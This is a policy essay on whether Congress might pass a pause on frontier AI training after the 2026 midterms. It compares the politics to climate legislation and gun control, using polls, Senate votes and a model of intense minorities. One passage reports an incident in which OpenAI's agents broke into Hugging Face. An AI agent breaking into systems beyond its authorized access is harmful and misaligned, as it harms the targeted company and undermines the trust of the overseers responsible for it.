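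People's reasons for opposing data centers are mostly local. In the August survey, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. A company could meet many of the local objections by using less water, paying for its own power lines or building somewhere more remote, but these changes would not make the systems it trains safer.

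Still, opposition to data centers and fear of AI are connected. CBS News found that a majority of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters also opposed data centers in their communities. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to harm society more than help it. But pause campaigners would have to persuade people worried about their water supply that training runs are also dangerous.

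Local bans have so far been a weak substitute for a pause. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027. The new limits could restrict later projects more.

### What the new majority plans to do

AI is not at the top of the Democrats' published agenda. For their first 100 days, they plan votes to reverse Republican cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and to restore expired tax credits for health insurance. They also plan extensive investigations of the administration. Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, said voters would punish inaction on affordability, health care and immigration.

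The morning after the election, Ansari called for a pause on day one, and Casar reposted her call the next day with the word "Yes!" But the winners whose AI plans MeriTalk described want milder measures. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan supports an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Manny Rutinel, elected to the House from Colorado, wants independent reviews before major model releases and mandatory reports of safety incidents. Talarico proposes tighter controls on chip exports and help for workers whose jobs are at risk. El-Sayed's agency could conceivably block a dangerous product, but it would not stop development in the meantime.

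Democrats are also divided over who in Congress should handle AI. In October, Jeffries did not rule out a select committee, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said where he stands.

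Hearings and subpoenas are the most likely early results, since they don't need Trump's signature. The Cato Institute expects broad AI legislation to stall but sees openings for bipartisan bills on privacy, chatbots and children's online safety. Members of both parties have also pushed for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defense bill.

The most substantial bipartisan proposal on frontier AI is a package by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. One of its bills, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most capable systems to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a floor vote in December. In exchange for these federal rules, the package would override state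 laws on how companies build AI models, and the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. It would presumably also block a state law halting frontier training, so Democrats who want a pause might have to give up on state-level pauses to get the safety rules most likely to pass.

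## Climate policy after 1988

People who want to keep the pause out of party politics cite climate change as their main warning. The parties did split over it, but it is harder to show that the split kept Congress from limiting emissions. In 1997, when Democratic and Republican voters barely disagreed about global warming, the Senate voted unanimously against the kind of treaty that might have limited emissions.

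### Two decades of failed limits

On 23 June 1988, James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a Senate committee he was 99 percent confident that the planet was warming and that natural variation did not explain it. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber 2013) reports that few Americans had heard or read about the subject before that hot summer. Republicans did not yet regard global warming as a Democratic issue. George H. W. Bush, then vice president and running for president, promised in August to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president he accepted a climate treaty in 1992, but only one without binding limits.

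Governments then began to negotiate binding limits on emissions. On 25 July 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It advised President Bill Clinton not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, which negotiators finished that December, set no limits for China or India. Clinton's administration signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

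Some senators tried to limit emissions through domestic law instead. Their main bills used cap and trade, in which the government sets a falling limit on total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit within it.

| Date | Measure | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Byrd–Hagel resolution | Senate, 95–0 |
| October 2003 | McCain–Lieberman bill | Senate, 43–55 |
| June 2005 | McCain–Lieberman bill, revised | Senate, 38–60 |
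| June 2008 | Lieberman–Warner bill, motion to end debate | Senate, 48–36, with 60 needed |
| June 2009 | Waxman–Markey bill | House, 219–212 |

These bills had some Republican support. Republican John McCain sponsored the first two, and seven Republicans voted to end debate on the Lieberman–Warner bill. Six absent senators said they would have voted the same way, including McCain and Barack Obama, who were then running against each other for president. With their votes, the bill would still have been about six short of the 60 it needed.

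The Waxman–Markey bill got further than any of them. Its targets were emissions 17 percent below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050. Eight House Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against. The Senate Democratic caucus soon had 60 members and kept that number for several months, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up in July 2010 and said he did not have a single Republican to work with.

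### How far the parties moved apart

Since 1997, Gallup has asked Americans when the effects of global warming will begin. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) breaks down the answers by party up to 2016, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives the results for March 2026. The table shows the share who said the effects had already begun.

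| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

The partisan gap on climate change widened by 30 points between 1997 and 2008, and Democrats accounted for 24 of them, although the usual story is that Republicans turned against climate science. Republican opinion changed abruptly only after that, when the share who thought the effects had begun fell by 13 points in two years. Pew's figures on AI resemble the early part of this pattern, with most of the rise in concern since 2021 among Democrats, although Republican concern has fallen since 2023.

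On other poll questions, the split appeared somewhat earlier. Dunlap and colleagues report that Democrats and Republicans were 10 points apart in 1997 on whether the news exaggerated global warming, and 38 points apart by 2004. In 2001, Gallup found that 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans attributed global warming to human activity. By 2026, the figures were 90 and 28 percent.

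Guber compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 to see whether this had happened only with climate change. In 1990, Democrats and Republicans were roughly equally worried about each of six environmental problems, including air pollution and the loss of rainforests. She combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 18 and estimated how much more a liberal Democrat worried than a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and sex. The difference was about 1 point in 1990, 2 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. The parties had come to disagree about the environment in general, and in 2010 they were further apart on global warming than on any of the other national problems Gallup asked about, including health care and terrorism.

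Members of Congress had divided much earlier. Guber notes that their environmental votes had always split along party lines, even when researchers found that party made little difference to the public's concern. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, has scored those votes since 1970, giving 100 percent to members who always vote as it wants. Dunlap and colleagues write that a once modest difference between the parties' scores has become a chasm. In 2017, Republican senators averaged 1 percent and Democratic senators 93 percent, according to Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*. Cama's *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard* (2026) reports that 118 Democrats in Congress had perfect scores for 2025. The scores cover far more than climate, and the group chooses which votes to count, so they are better for comparing the parties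 over time than for judging how far apart the parties are on a particular bill.

### What drove the split

Many writers blame companies that stood to lose from limits on emissions. Dunlap and colleagues describe an alliance of fossil fuel corporations, the US Chamber of Commerce, conservative think tanks and media, and a small number of dissenting scientists. It became more active after Obama's election because it feared a climate law and a climate treaty. In 2009, groups in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, directed much of their supporters' anger at the climate bill. Some of those groups had secret donors. One of the largest, Americans for Prosperity, belonged to a donor network led by Charles and David Koch that supported Republican candidates and pushed them to the right.

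Merkley and Stecula (2020) offered a different explanation in *Party Cues in the News*, arguing that messages from Democratic politicians drove Republican voters away from climate science. They set out their evidence in *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, written for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that often criticizes the environmental movement. Between 1984 and 2014, people who denied climate science appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles on the subject, and most groups of deniers appeared less often over time. Democrats were much more prominent, at times appearing in more than half of climate stories, while Republicans had recently appeared in fewer than a tenth.

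Democrats' messages were also clearer than Republicans'. At least 90 percent of Democratic messages in those stories supported climate science or action to cut emissions. During George W. Bush's presidency, fewer than 20 percent of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. Republicans who followed the news therefore heard far more from Democrats than from their own party. Al Gore appeared in more than half of Fox News's climate stories in 2007, the year after the release of his global warming documentary, *An Inconvenient Truth*. Around the time of the film's release, Gallup found that 75 percent of Republicans disliked him.

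Merkley and Stecula matched the news coverage to 172 poll questions and found that Republicans became more skeptical as Democratic messages became more common. They then ran a survey experiment in which Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more skeptical views.

Gallup's polls only partly fit this explanation. The share of Republicans who thought warming's effects had begun was 45 percent in 2006, 46 percent in 2007 and 42 percent in 2008, so Gore's fame had little visible effect on Republican opinion. The share fell to 32 percent in 2009. Republicans could have been reacting to Obama, a far more powerful Democratic messenger than Gore. But the recession, the Tea Party and the industry's campaign against Waxman–Markey all came within about the same year, and even Democrats became less likely to say that the effects had begun. The experiment's evidence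 that backlash exists is stronger than the polls' evidence of how much of the partisan split it caused.

The two explanations also concern different people. Merkley and Stecula allow that the industry's campaign may have had an important influence on Republican officeholders, even if it seldom reached voters through the news. Officeholders matter more than voters to a bill in the Senate, because a senator who fears a well-funded primary opponent can vote against it long before most of his voters have an opinion.

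Studies of voters agree that people learned from politicians which side to take on climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared conservatives' doubts about the scientific consensus on climate change and on evolution. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were much more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to their doubts about evolution, which probably began earlier. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Tesler also found evidence in a survey experiment that Americans would be less skeptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted that people cause warming.

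Guber found a similar pattern in 2010. Democrats who said they understood global warming well worried about it more than other Democrats did, while Republicans who said so worried less than other Republicans. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, found that more educated liberals and Democrats were more likely to accept the science, but that this relationship was weaker or reversed among conservatives and Republicans. Both results fit Zaller's account of attentive voters and give campaigners reason to doubt that Republicans will support a pause once they know more about AI.

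Republican leaders were vague about climate change for years, which left Democrats to define the issue. Trump has already been clear about superintelligence, so by Merkley and Stecula's argument, Democrats who adopted the pause might do less extra damage than Gore may have done to climate policy. They could still drive away Republicans who disagree with Trump on AI, whose support matters most for a pause.

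### Whether the split caused the stalemate

The Byrd–Hagel vote is the strongest evidence that climate limits would have failed even without partisan polarization. Every senator who voted, Republican or Democrat, opposed the kind of agreement that Clinton's negotiators reached a few months later. At the time, the parties' voters were only 4 points apart on whether warming had begun. Senators objected that the United States would pay while its competitors did not, a concern that did not depend on party.

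The resolution did not reject all limits, however. Some Democrats who supported it, including John Kerry of Massachusetts, wanted a treaty and treated the vote as an instruction to include developing countries in it. Kerry later helped write a cap-and-trade bill. The vote is therefore evidence of unanimous opposition to a costly commitment that China and India did not share, but not of unanimous opposition to acting on climate change.

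Voters also never pressed Congress very hard. Guber found that average concern about global warming stayed between "only a little" and "a fair amount" from 1989 to 2010. In March 2010, while the Senate was still deciding what to do about the House bill, Americans worried about global warming less than about any of the seven other environmental problems Gallup listed. Dunlap and colleagues give other reasons the legislation didn't pass, including the recession, the administration's initial failure to make the bill a priority, and national environmental groups' decision to work with corporate leaders instead of building grassroots support.

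Polarization did more damage between 2008 and 2010. The Lieberman–Warner bill had needed about six more senators, and Democrats gained more seats than that in the next election. The new Senate would have come close to 60 votes if every earlier supporter, or a successor from the same party, had still backed cap and trade. But Republican support disappeared, and several Democrats from coal and manufacturing states remained opposed. McCain, who had sponsored cap and trade in 2003, criticized Waxman–Markey in 2009 and faced a conservative primary challenger the next year. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary in 2010. His position on climate was one of several that had angered local conservatives.

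On this evidence, the party split explains almost nothing about 1997, but it may well have deprived climate campaigners of the few votes they lacked in 2010. Even with those votes, they would have needed nearly all the Democrats, and the Democrats who objected did so over cost. A pause could face both problems, because it would be expensive for a powerful industry, as Kyoto would have been, and its supporters would have no Republican bloc to begin with.

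The effect of cost on climate policy can be studied in other countries, where parties are less divided. Tesler found that the United States was the only nation in his comparison where following politics made conservatives more skeptical about climate change and liberals more convinced. Norway introduced a carbon tax in 1991, and in 2008 all but one of the parties in its parliament signed a joint agreement on climate policy. Despite this agreement, Norway did not give up oil and gas, its most profitable industry. Its domestic emissions were still higher in 2010 than in 1990, largely because oil and gas production had grown.

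Britain is a better example for people who fear polarization. Only a handful of members of Parliament voted against its Climate Change Act of 2008, which set a legally binding emissions target, and governments of both main parties kept the act in force for many years. British emissions fell by about half between 1990 and 2022, but the law cannot account for the whole decline, because Britain had already begun to replace coal with North Sea gas for commercial reasons. Cheap gas also did much to lower emissions from power stations in the United States, which fell after 2007 even though Congress had passed no limit. Division in Congress therefore delayed climate policy more than it delayed emissions cuts.

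### The argument over the analogy

Campaigners and researchers worried about AI have drawn opposite lessons from this history. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post for AI safety advocates, uses Guber's data to warn against letting AI risk polarize the public in the same way. It recommends patience, humility and respect for people who disagree. It also points out that most people's opinions about AI risk were still weak and did not follow existing political lines.

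An online argument about whether to describe the AI safety movement as two opposing camps turned partly to climate change. One participant held that advocates of caution have strong arguments but small numbers, so they do well in a discussion but badly in a fight. He thought polarization had left Americans debating whether climate change was real instead of what to do about it. His opponent replied that most countries treat climate change as a bipartisan issue and that other obstacles have slowed progress far more. On this view, the claim that polarization is the reason climate change remains unsolved and the claim that AI would suffer in the same way each need separate proof.

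The opponent is right that the claims are separate, and the history only partly supports the first. But action by other countries would help a pause less than it helped cut emissions. Britain could cut its own emissions while Congress argued, but the leading AI companies are American, so if Congress blocks a pause, no other country can impose one on most of the industry.

A third participant accepted that climate politics had polarized but thought it had mattered little, because clean energy became cheap enough to spread without much help from government. He added that polarization would matter far more for AI if making it safe required large government support. Solar panels were about 400 times as expensive in 1975 as in 2023, according to *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, and today a utility can buy them simply to save money. But no invention will make it profitable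 for every company to stop training its most advanced systems, so a pause would require large government support. Polarization would therefore probably hurt a pause more than it hurt climate policy.

### Where the analogy fits and where it breaks

The most direct similarity is the demand that competitors accept limits too. Byrd and Hagel made this demand of developing countries, and people who oppose a domestic halt on AI make it of China. This objection can unite the parties against a pause as easily as it united them against Kyoto. Both issues are also technical enough that most voters have to rely on someone else's judgment, so party leaders can influence their views. A prominent figure on the left brought each issue to national attention, although Sanders, unlike Gore, has never been his party's presidential nominee.

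Speed is the most important difference between climate change and AI risk. On Gallup's question about whether warming's effects had begun, the gap between the parties grew from 4 points to 34 in 11 years. Climate campaigners who lost in 2010 could wait for cheaper technology and a friendlier Congress, and in 2022 Congress passed a large package of clean-energy subsidies. People who think companies may build an uncontrollable AI system within a few years cannot count on another attempt. This makes a party split more dangerous for them, but it also makes it riskier to spend years building a coalition that could prevent one.

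A pause would have to regulate far fewer parties than climate policy does. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a summer 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI laboratories and perhaps a dozen or two states that matter. Inspectors could plausibly watch all of the laboratories, but they could not watch every car and furnace. This advantage may not last. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who expect restrictions on development to become less workable as the number of developers grows.

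Scientists can track the planet's temperature, but they have no comparable measure of how close an AI system is to escaping control. But even visible disasters did less to advance climate policy than campaigners hoped. Discover's *Politicos Steer the Climate Debate* describes a study in which extreme weather had no effect on how threatened Americans felt by climate change. News coverage did have an effect, but the amount of coverage depended mostly on what politicians and advocates were saying.

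*Notes from the other existential risk* describes a similar reaction to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the initial shock, some people argued that the agents were only taking part in a test with their safeguards deliberately switched off, and the media turned to other stories. A more serious accident might be harder to explain away. Campaigners should still expect politicians to disagree within days about what it means, and should have a bill and sponsors from both parties ready beforehand.

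A pause would be easier to defend on household costs than limits on emissions were. Those limits threatened to raise fuel and electricity prices, which gave opponents a simple message for any voter with a car. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, people could presumably keep using the AI products they already have, and slower construction of data centers might even keep their electricity bills down. They would lose benefits they do not have yet. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that AI companies promise benefits on the scale of curing cancer, which nobody claimed for fossil fuels. Opponents of a pause could tell a patient that Congress was delaying her treatment, and supporters could not easily prove them wrong.

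Leading AI companies have themselves asked for limits, and this difference from climate politics gives campaigners the most hope. For much of the history of the climate movement, few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the problem. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* made this comparison in 2023, when many AI researchers had already admitted that the dangers were serious. Republicans who distrust environmentalists might listen to businesspeople who are asking Congress to restrain their own companies.

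But climate campaigners also had corporate support by the time they lost. Dunlap and colleagues describe growing acceptance among companies by 2007 that the country had to limit greenhouse gases. National environmental groups built much of their strategy on this support, but it did not bring them enough Republican votes. Exxon later endorsed a carbon tax, which Congress has never passed. Companies can sincerely accept that a problem exists and still prefer a mild rule to a strict one, and pay lobbyists to fight over the details. Amodei and Altman have requested measures much milder than a pause. Their support could help campaigners persuade Republicans that the danger is real, but campaigners would then have to win the vote for a pause against some of the same AI companies.

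## Gun control and the power of an intense minority

Weak public interest helps explain why Congress did so little about climate change, but it explains less about gun control. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, 86 percent of respondents to an ABC News–Washington Post poll supported background checks on people who buy guns online or at gun shows (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, *Guns and Votes*, 2016). Three days after the poll ended, the Senate voted on an amendment by Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican. It would have required those checks but exempted private sales made in person (The Washington Times, 2013).

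The amendment got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) counts 55 real supporters, because Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, switched to "no" so he could call the measure up again. ProPublica's record of the vote shows four Republicans in favor and, besides Reid, four Democrats against. The filibuster explains part of this result, since most senators supported the amendment. But 45 senators opposed a measure that, according to a Pew survey from that January, had majority support in all but two states.

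Polls probably exaggerated that support. When Pew asked whether it was more important to control gun ownership or to protect gun rights, only 51 percent chose control and 45 percent chose rights. In 2016, Maine voters rejected wider background checks by about 52 to 48 percent, and Nevada voters approved them by less than one percentage point. A pause that is popular in polls could lose support in the same way once opponents campaign against it.

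### How a few voters can outweigh many

Even if the polls are right, a legislator can lose votes by supporting a popular measure. Suppose a share *m* of voters supports it, and a fraction *a* of those supporters will choose a candidate on this issue alone. Among the opponents, a fraction *b* will do so. A legislator who supports the measure gains *m·a* and loses (1 − *m*)*·b*, so support costs votes on balance whenever

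(1 − *m*)*·b* > *m·a*.

The figures in the table are invented to illustrate this.

| Situation | Support (*m*) | Supporters who vote on it (*a*) | Opponents who vote on it (*b*) | Votes gained | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular measure, intense opponents | 85% | 5% | 40% | 4.25% | 6% |
| Same measure, better organized supporters | 85% | 8% | 40% | 6.8% | 6% |
| Same intensity, more support | 90% | 5% | 40% | 4.5% | 4% |
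| A party primary with opinion evenly split | 50% | 5% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |

In the first row, a measure with 85 percent support loses the legislator 1.75 percent of the electorate. Campaigners could reverse this by persuading about 4 percent more of the public, or by getting about 2 percent more of their existing supporters to vote on the issue. In the primary, where only half the voters support the measure, opponents need to be only slightly more intense than supporters to have the same effect.

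Bouton and colleagues' formal model adds two considerations. A group's influence on a senator depends on its size and how much its members care, but also on how likely they are to know how the senator voted and how many of them might change their vote. In their notation, the senator gains by siding with the minority when

*n*ₘ*φ*ₘ*χ*ₘ*α*ₘ > *n*ₘₐⱼ*φ*ₘₐⱼ*χ*ₘₐⱼ*α*ₘₐⱼ,

where the left side describes the minority and the right side the majority. Here *n* is a group's size, *α* is how much its members care, and *χ* is the chance that they know the senator's record. The last term, *φ*, is higher when members have similar political loyalties, because a senator's vote can then win or lose more of them at once. A gun owner who would never vote for a Democrat has no influence on a Democratic senator, however much he cares about guns.

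### What senators do before an election

In the model, voters give more weight to a senator's recent votes, so senators who favor gun control support it early in their six-year terms and retreat from it as an election approaches. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (2019), by the same team, tests this prediction on 1,460 votes that senators cast on gun measures between 1994 and 2012. Because a third of the Senate faces election every two years, the paper can compare senators who were at different points in their terms when they voted on the same bill.

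Democratic senators were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights in the last two years of a term than in the first four. Among the same senators followed over time, the difference was about 10 points. Tom Harkin of Iowa cast 11 votes on guns and sided with gun owners only once, in 2008, when he was up for re-election. Democrats who were retiring or held safe seats did not shift in this way. The shift also appeared only in states with a middling number of subscribers to gun magazines. Democrats could apparently ignore gun owners in states with few subscribers, and they sided with gun owners throughout their terms in states with many.

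Republicans voted for gun rights at every stage of their terms and were about 42 points more likely to do so than Democrats. An approaching election made a much smaller difference. Fear of gun owners can explain why some Democrats broke with their party, but most opposition to gun control came from Republicans, who may simply have believed in gun rights. Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi, for example, said in *Wicker Opposes Expanded Background Checks* (2013) that he would never support an attempt to undermine the Second Amendment.

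Bouton and colleagues also studied environmental protection and abortion, where the balance of intensity differed from that on gun control. Environmental groups had committed voters, while opponents of environmental rules mostly cared about taxes and regulation in general. Republican senators were more likely to vote for environmental protection near an election, but only by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points. On abortion, where both sides had committed voters, senators voted with their party whether or not an election was near. If AI comes to resemble abortion, campaigners will be able to predict a senator's vote on a pause almost entirely from the senator's party.

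### How gun owners became a political force

The power of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights organization, came mainly from members who wrote to Congress and voted, rather than from money. Lobbyists spent only about 2 percent as much on gun regulation as on finance and insurance. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe has studied how the NRA acquired such a membership. According to *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, he read 422 editorials on gun control in the NRA's magazine from 1930 to 2008, along with more than 3,200 letters about guns in four newspapers. Four-fifths of the editorials promoted an identity for gun owners as law-abiding, patriotic citizens.

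The NRA's editorials devoted little space to whether gun control reduced crime. Good Authority's *This Is How the NRA Politically Weaponized Its Membership* (2017) reports that nearly three-quarters of them presented regulation as an attack on gun owners. Nearly two-thirds of pro-gun letters to newspapers used the same kind of language, and the letters changed as the editorials did. Letters in favor of gun control rarely described a community of supporters. People who write to newspapers are unusually committed, and the NRA may have borrowed some of its themes from them. But the NRA also ran shooting programs that drew more than a million participants a year, so members heard its message among people they already knew.

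Goss (2006), in *Disarmed*, asked why supporters of gun control had built nothing comparable. She rejected the usual answer that they did not care enough. In one national survey, 20 percent of people who wanted police permits for gun buyers called gun control one of the most important issues, compared with 12 percent of those who opposed permits. In 1987, 9 percent of the public said they cared enough to work for gun control, and 10 percent said they cared enough to work against it. Yet in 1996, people who favored gun rights had done something about the issue at roughly double the rate of people who favored gun control. The NRA had about 4 million members in 2004, while all the gun-control groups together had at most 268,000 in 2005.

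In the formula, *a* was low partly because nobody had given supporters enough to do. Goss told Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy that successful movements had support from outside institutions, such as the Black churches behind the civil rights movement, and a message based on widely shared values. Gun-control groups lacked both. She thought their most important mistake was to begin with sweeping national demands, including a ban on handguns, which put gun owners on the defensive. She believed that most American policy develops gradually from states and localities.

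Campaigners for a pause are also starting with a sweeping national demand. They have a better reason than the handgun campaigners did, because companies could respond to a halt in one state by training the same systems in another. But they could still use state campaigns on testing or incident reporting to recruit members who would later work for a halt. They may not have long, since the leading bipartisan AI package in the House would override state laws on how companies build models. Gun-rights groups similarly persuaded state legislatures to take away cities' power to regulate firearms.

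### The NRA joins the Republicans

Activists within the NRA took control of it at its 1977 annual meeting, and in 1980 the organization endorsed Ronald Reagan for president. Lacombe (2021) argues in *A Culmination and a Crossroads* that the NRA's alliance with the Republican Party made it more powerful. The NRA previously had to rouse its members whenever Congress considered gun control, but after the alliance formed, Republican leaders often kept the subject off the agenda.

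The parties divided slowly over gun control. In May 1994, 38 Republicans helped the House pass a ban on assault weapons by 216 to 214. The ban, which became part of that year's crime law, stopped the manufacture and sale to civilians of many semiautomatic weapons and of magazines that held more than ten rounds, but people could keep those they already owned. Two months after Bill Clinton signed the law, Democrats lost 54 House seats and their majority. Clinton later blamed the gun lobby for many of those losses, although voters were also angry about taxes and his failed health care plan.

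The ban's sponsors had agreed to let it expire after ten years in order to get it passed. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew it as part of a bill to protect gun manufacturers from lawsuits. The NRA then turned against the bill, and senators rejected it 90 to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House Republican leaders never held a vote on one, so the ban lapsed that September without the NRA's allies having to win a vote to end it. In April 2013, after the Sandy Hook shooting, a new assault-weapons ban got only 40 votes in the Senate.

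By then, a Republican who supported gun control had to worry about his primary. In 2022, Representative Chris Jacobs of New York ended his re-election campaign a week after saying he would vote for an assault weapons ban. Tony Gonzales, whose Texas district includes Uvalde, voted for a much milder law that year after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school there. The state party censured him, and in 2024 he won a primary runoff by fewer than 500 votes against a challenger who made videos about guns. These are prominent cases, and both men had angered conservatives in other ways or had new voters to win over, but cautious colleagues would still have noticed what happened to them.

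The alliance also hurt the NRA. Lacombe argues that a group that depends on warning its members of threats has trouble when it keeps winning, so the NRA exaggerated the threats and added other conservative grievances to its message. That made it harder to court Democrats or recruit the many new gun owners of 2020, some of whom had joined protests on the left. The NRA had thrived after defeats, when Congress passed gun laws in 1968 and the early 1990s, because it could tell members that the danger was real. Opponents of a pause are therefore likely to be better organized the year after its supporters win than the year before.

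### What gun-control groups gained

Gun-control groups became much stronger after Sandy Hook. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, pledged $50 million to start Everytown for Gun Safety. It merged with Moms Demand Action, a volunteer group that began as a Facebook page the day after the shooting. By 2016, they had about 3.5 million supporters together, according to WGBH's *A Million Mom Army and a Billionaire Take On the NRA* (2016). That figure is hard to compare with the NRA's because supporters are not necessarily dues-paying members. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Michael Bloomberg and the Gun Violence Prevention Movement* reports that Everytown's revenue is nearly three times that of any similar group and that some advocates privately find its influence suffocating.

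The Democratic Party deserves only part of the credit for this growth. Bloomberg was an independent when he made his pledge, and the first volunteers joined because of a massacre rather than a party platform. But the party supplied majorities in state legislatures. Colorado's Democrats required background checks on private sales and limited magazine sizes in March 2013. Six months later, voters recalled two state senators who had supported the laws, including the Senate president, in low-turnout elections. The formula would predict this response from an intense minority, but the laws stayed in force. Virginia's Democrats expanded background checks in 2020, soon after winning both chambers.

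Other state laws advanced with little publicity and no party fight. Goss counted about 80 laws that 40 states passed between 2004 and 2014 on gun access for people with severe mental illness. Most tightened the rules, and she said the NRA had accepted laws of this kind. So campaigners did not need a party's backing for measures that gun owners did not consider a threat.

The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of June 2022 came closer to that quiet approach than to the Democrats' program. It gave officials more time to check the juvenile and mental health records of gun buyers under 21, made it a federal crime to buy a gun for someone barred from having one, restricted gun ownership by people convicted of violence against a dating partner, and clarified which sellers need a federal license. It provided $750 million for state crisis programs, including "red flag" laws that let courts temporarily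 take guns from dangerous people, and billions for mental health and school safety. It did not ban any weapon or require the background checks on private sales that most Americans told pollsters they wanted.

The Senate passed the bill by 65 to 33, with 15 Republicans in favor, and the House by 234 to 193, with 14. The NRA and Donald Trump, who was then out of office, opposed it. The shootings in Uvalde and at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, had put pressure on Congress, as Sandy Hook had, but this time Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, supported a deal, and John Cornyn of Texas, a conservative with a strong record on gun rights, negotiated it. The NRA was also distracted by lawsuits and financial trouble. Nineteen states already had red flag laws, so the money for them went to a policy that had already been tried.

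Only two of the 15 Republican senators, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Todd Young of Indiana, were running for re-election that year, and both won. Four others were retiring. This fits Bouton and colleagues' idea that senators take risks when voters cannot soon punish them, although they had not found that Republicans changed their votes on guns near elections. Cornyn's punishment may only have been delayed. In 2026, his party nominated Ken Paxton for his seat. Paxton had attacked the gun law, though he had many other complaints about Cornyn.

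The Act is good evidence that a modest bill can get 60 votes on a thoroughly polarized issue, but poor evidence that a pause would. Democrats gave up their most important demands to win 15 Republican votes, and the equivalent on AI would be a law on testing and incident reports that let development continue.

### Who would be the intense minority on AI

Very few Americans vote mainly on AI. Less than 1 percent named AI and data centers as their top issue in October's New York Times/Siena poll. The figures for guns are not much higher. Only 4 percent of Americans called guns the country's most important problem in January 2013, a month after Sandy Hook, and less than 2 percent did in 2017. An issue can influence senators without ranking high in a national poll, as long as the people who care about it are organized and willing to change their votes.

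Pause campaigners could become that minority. They already care more about the issue than nearly anyone else, and few voters are firmly committed to training larger models. If nobody organized against them, they would be in a similar position to environmental voters, who moved Republican senators by a point or two. But they would need many more members, and in the right places. Under Bouton and colleagues' model, supporters in San Francisco would have little influence because Democrats hold safe seats there. Supporters who would vote for a Democrat anyway would have little influence wherever they lived.

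The AI companies and their investors have the opposite problem. Their political committees have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, but the industry employs too few people to swing many of them. Its customers are far more numerous, but a pause that left current products on sale would take nothing familiar away from them, and Goss points out that people feel a threatened loss more strongly than a possible gain. That would change if a pause caused a stock market crash that reduced people's retirement savings, or stopped companies from repairing products people used at work.

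Companies could also try to organize their users. In March 2024, TikTok urged its users to call Congress about a bill to force the app's sale or ban it, and they flooded congressional offices. The House passed the bill six days later by 352 to 65. TikTok's users were numerous and annoyed, but many were too young to vote, and legislators had no reason to think the rest would still be angry in November. Goss told Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy that tobacco companies had a similar weakness because, although they were rich and powerful, smokers never organized to defend cigarettes as gun owners did to defend guns.

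A party could give the AI industry the voters it lacks. Trump's voters were almost evenly split on a pause in September's Politico poll, which is close to the last row of the table. If Republicans saw a halt as a Democratic attack on their president, some would vote against a senator who supported it even if they had no strong views about AI. In a primary, supporting a pause would lose the senator votes overall if these voters even slightly outnumbered the Republicans who would vote for a candidate because of that support.

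## Tobacco control without a clear party divide

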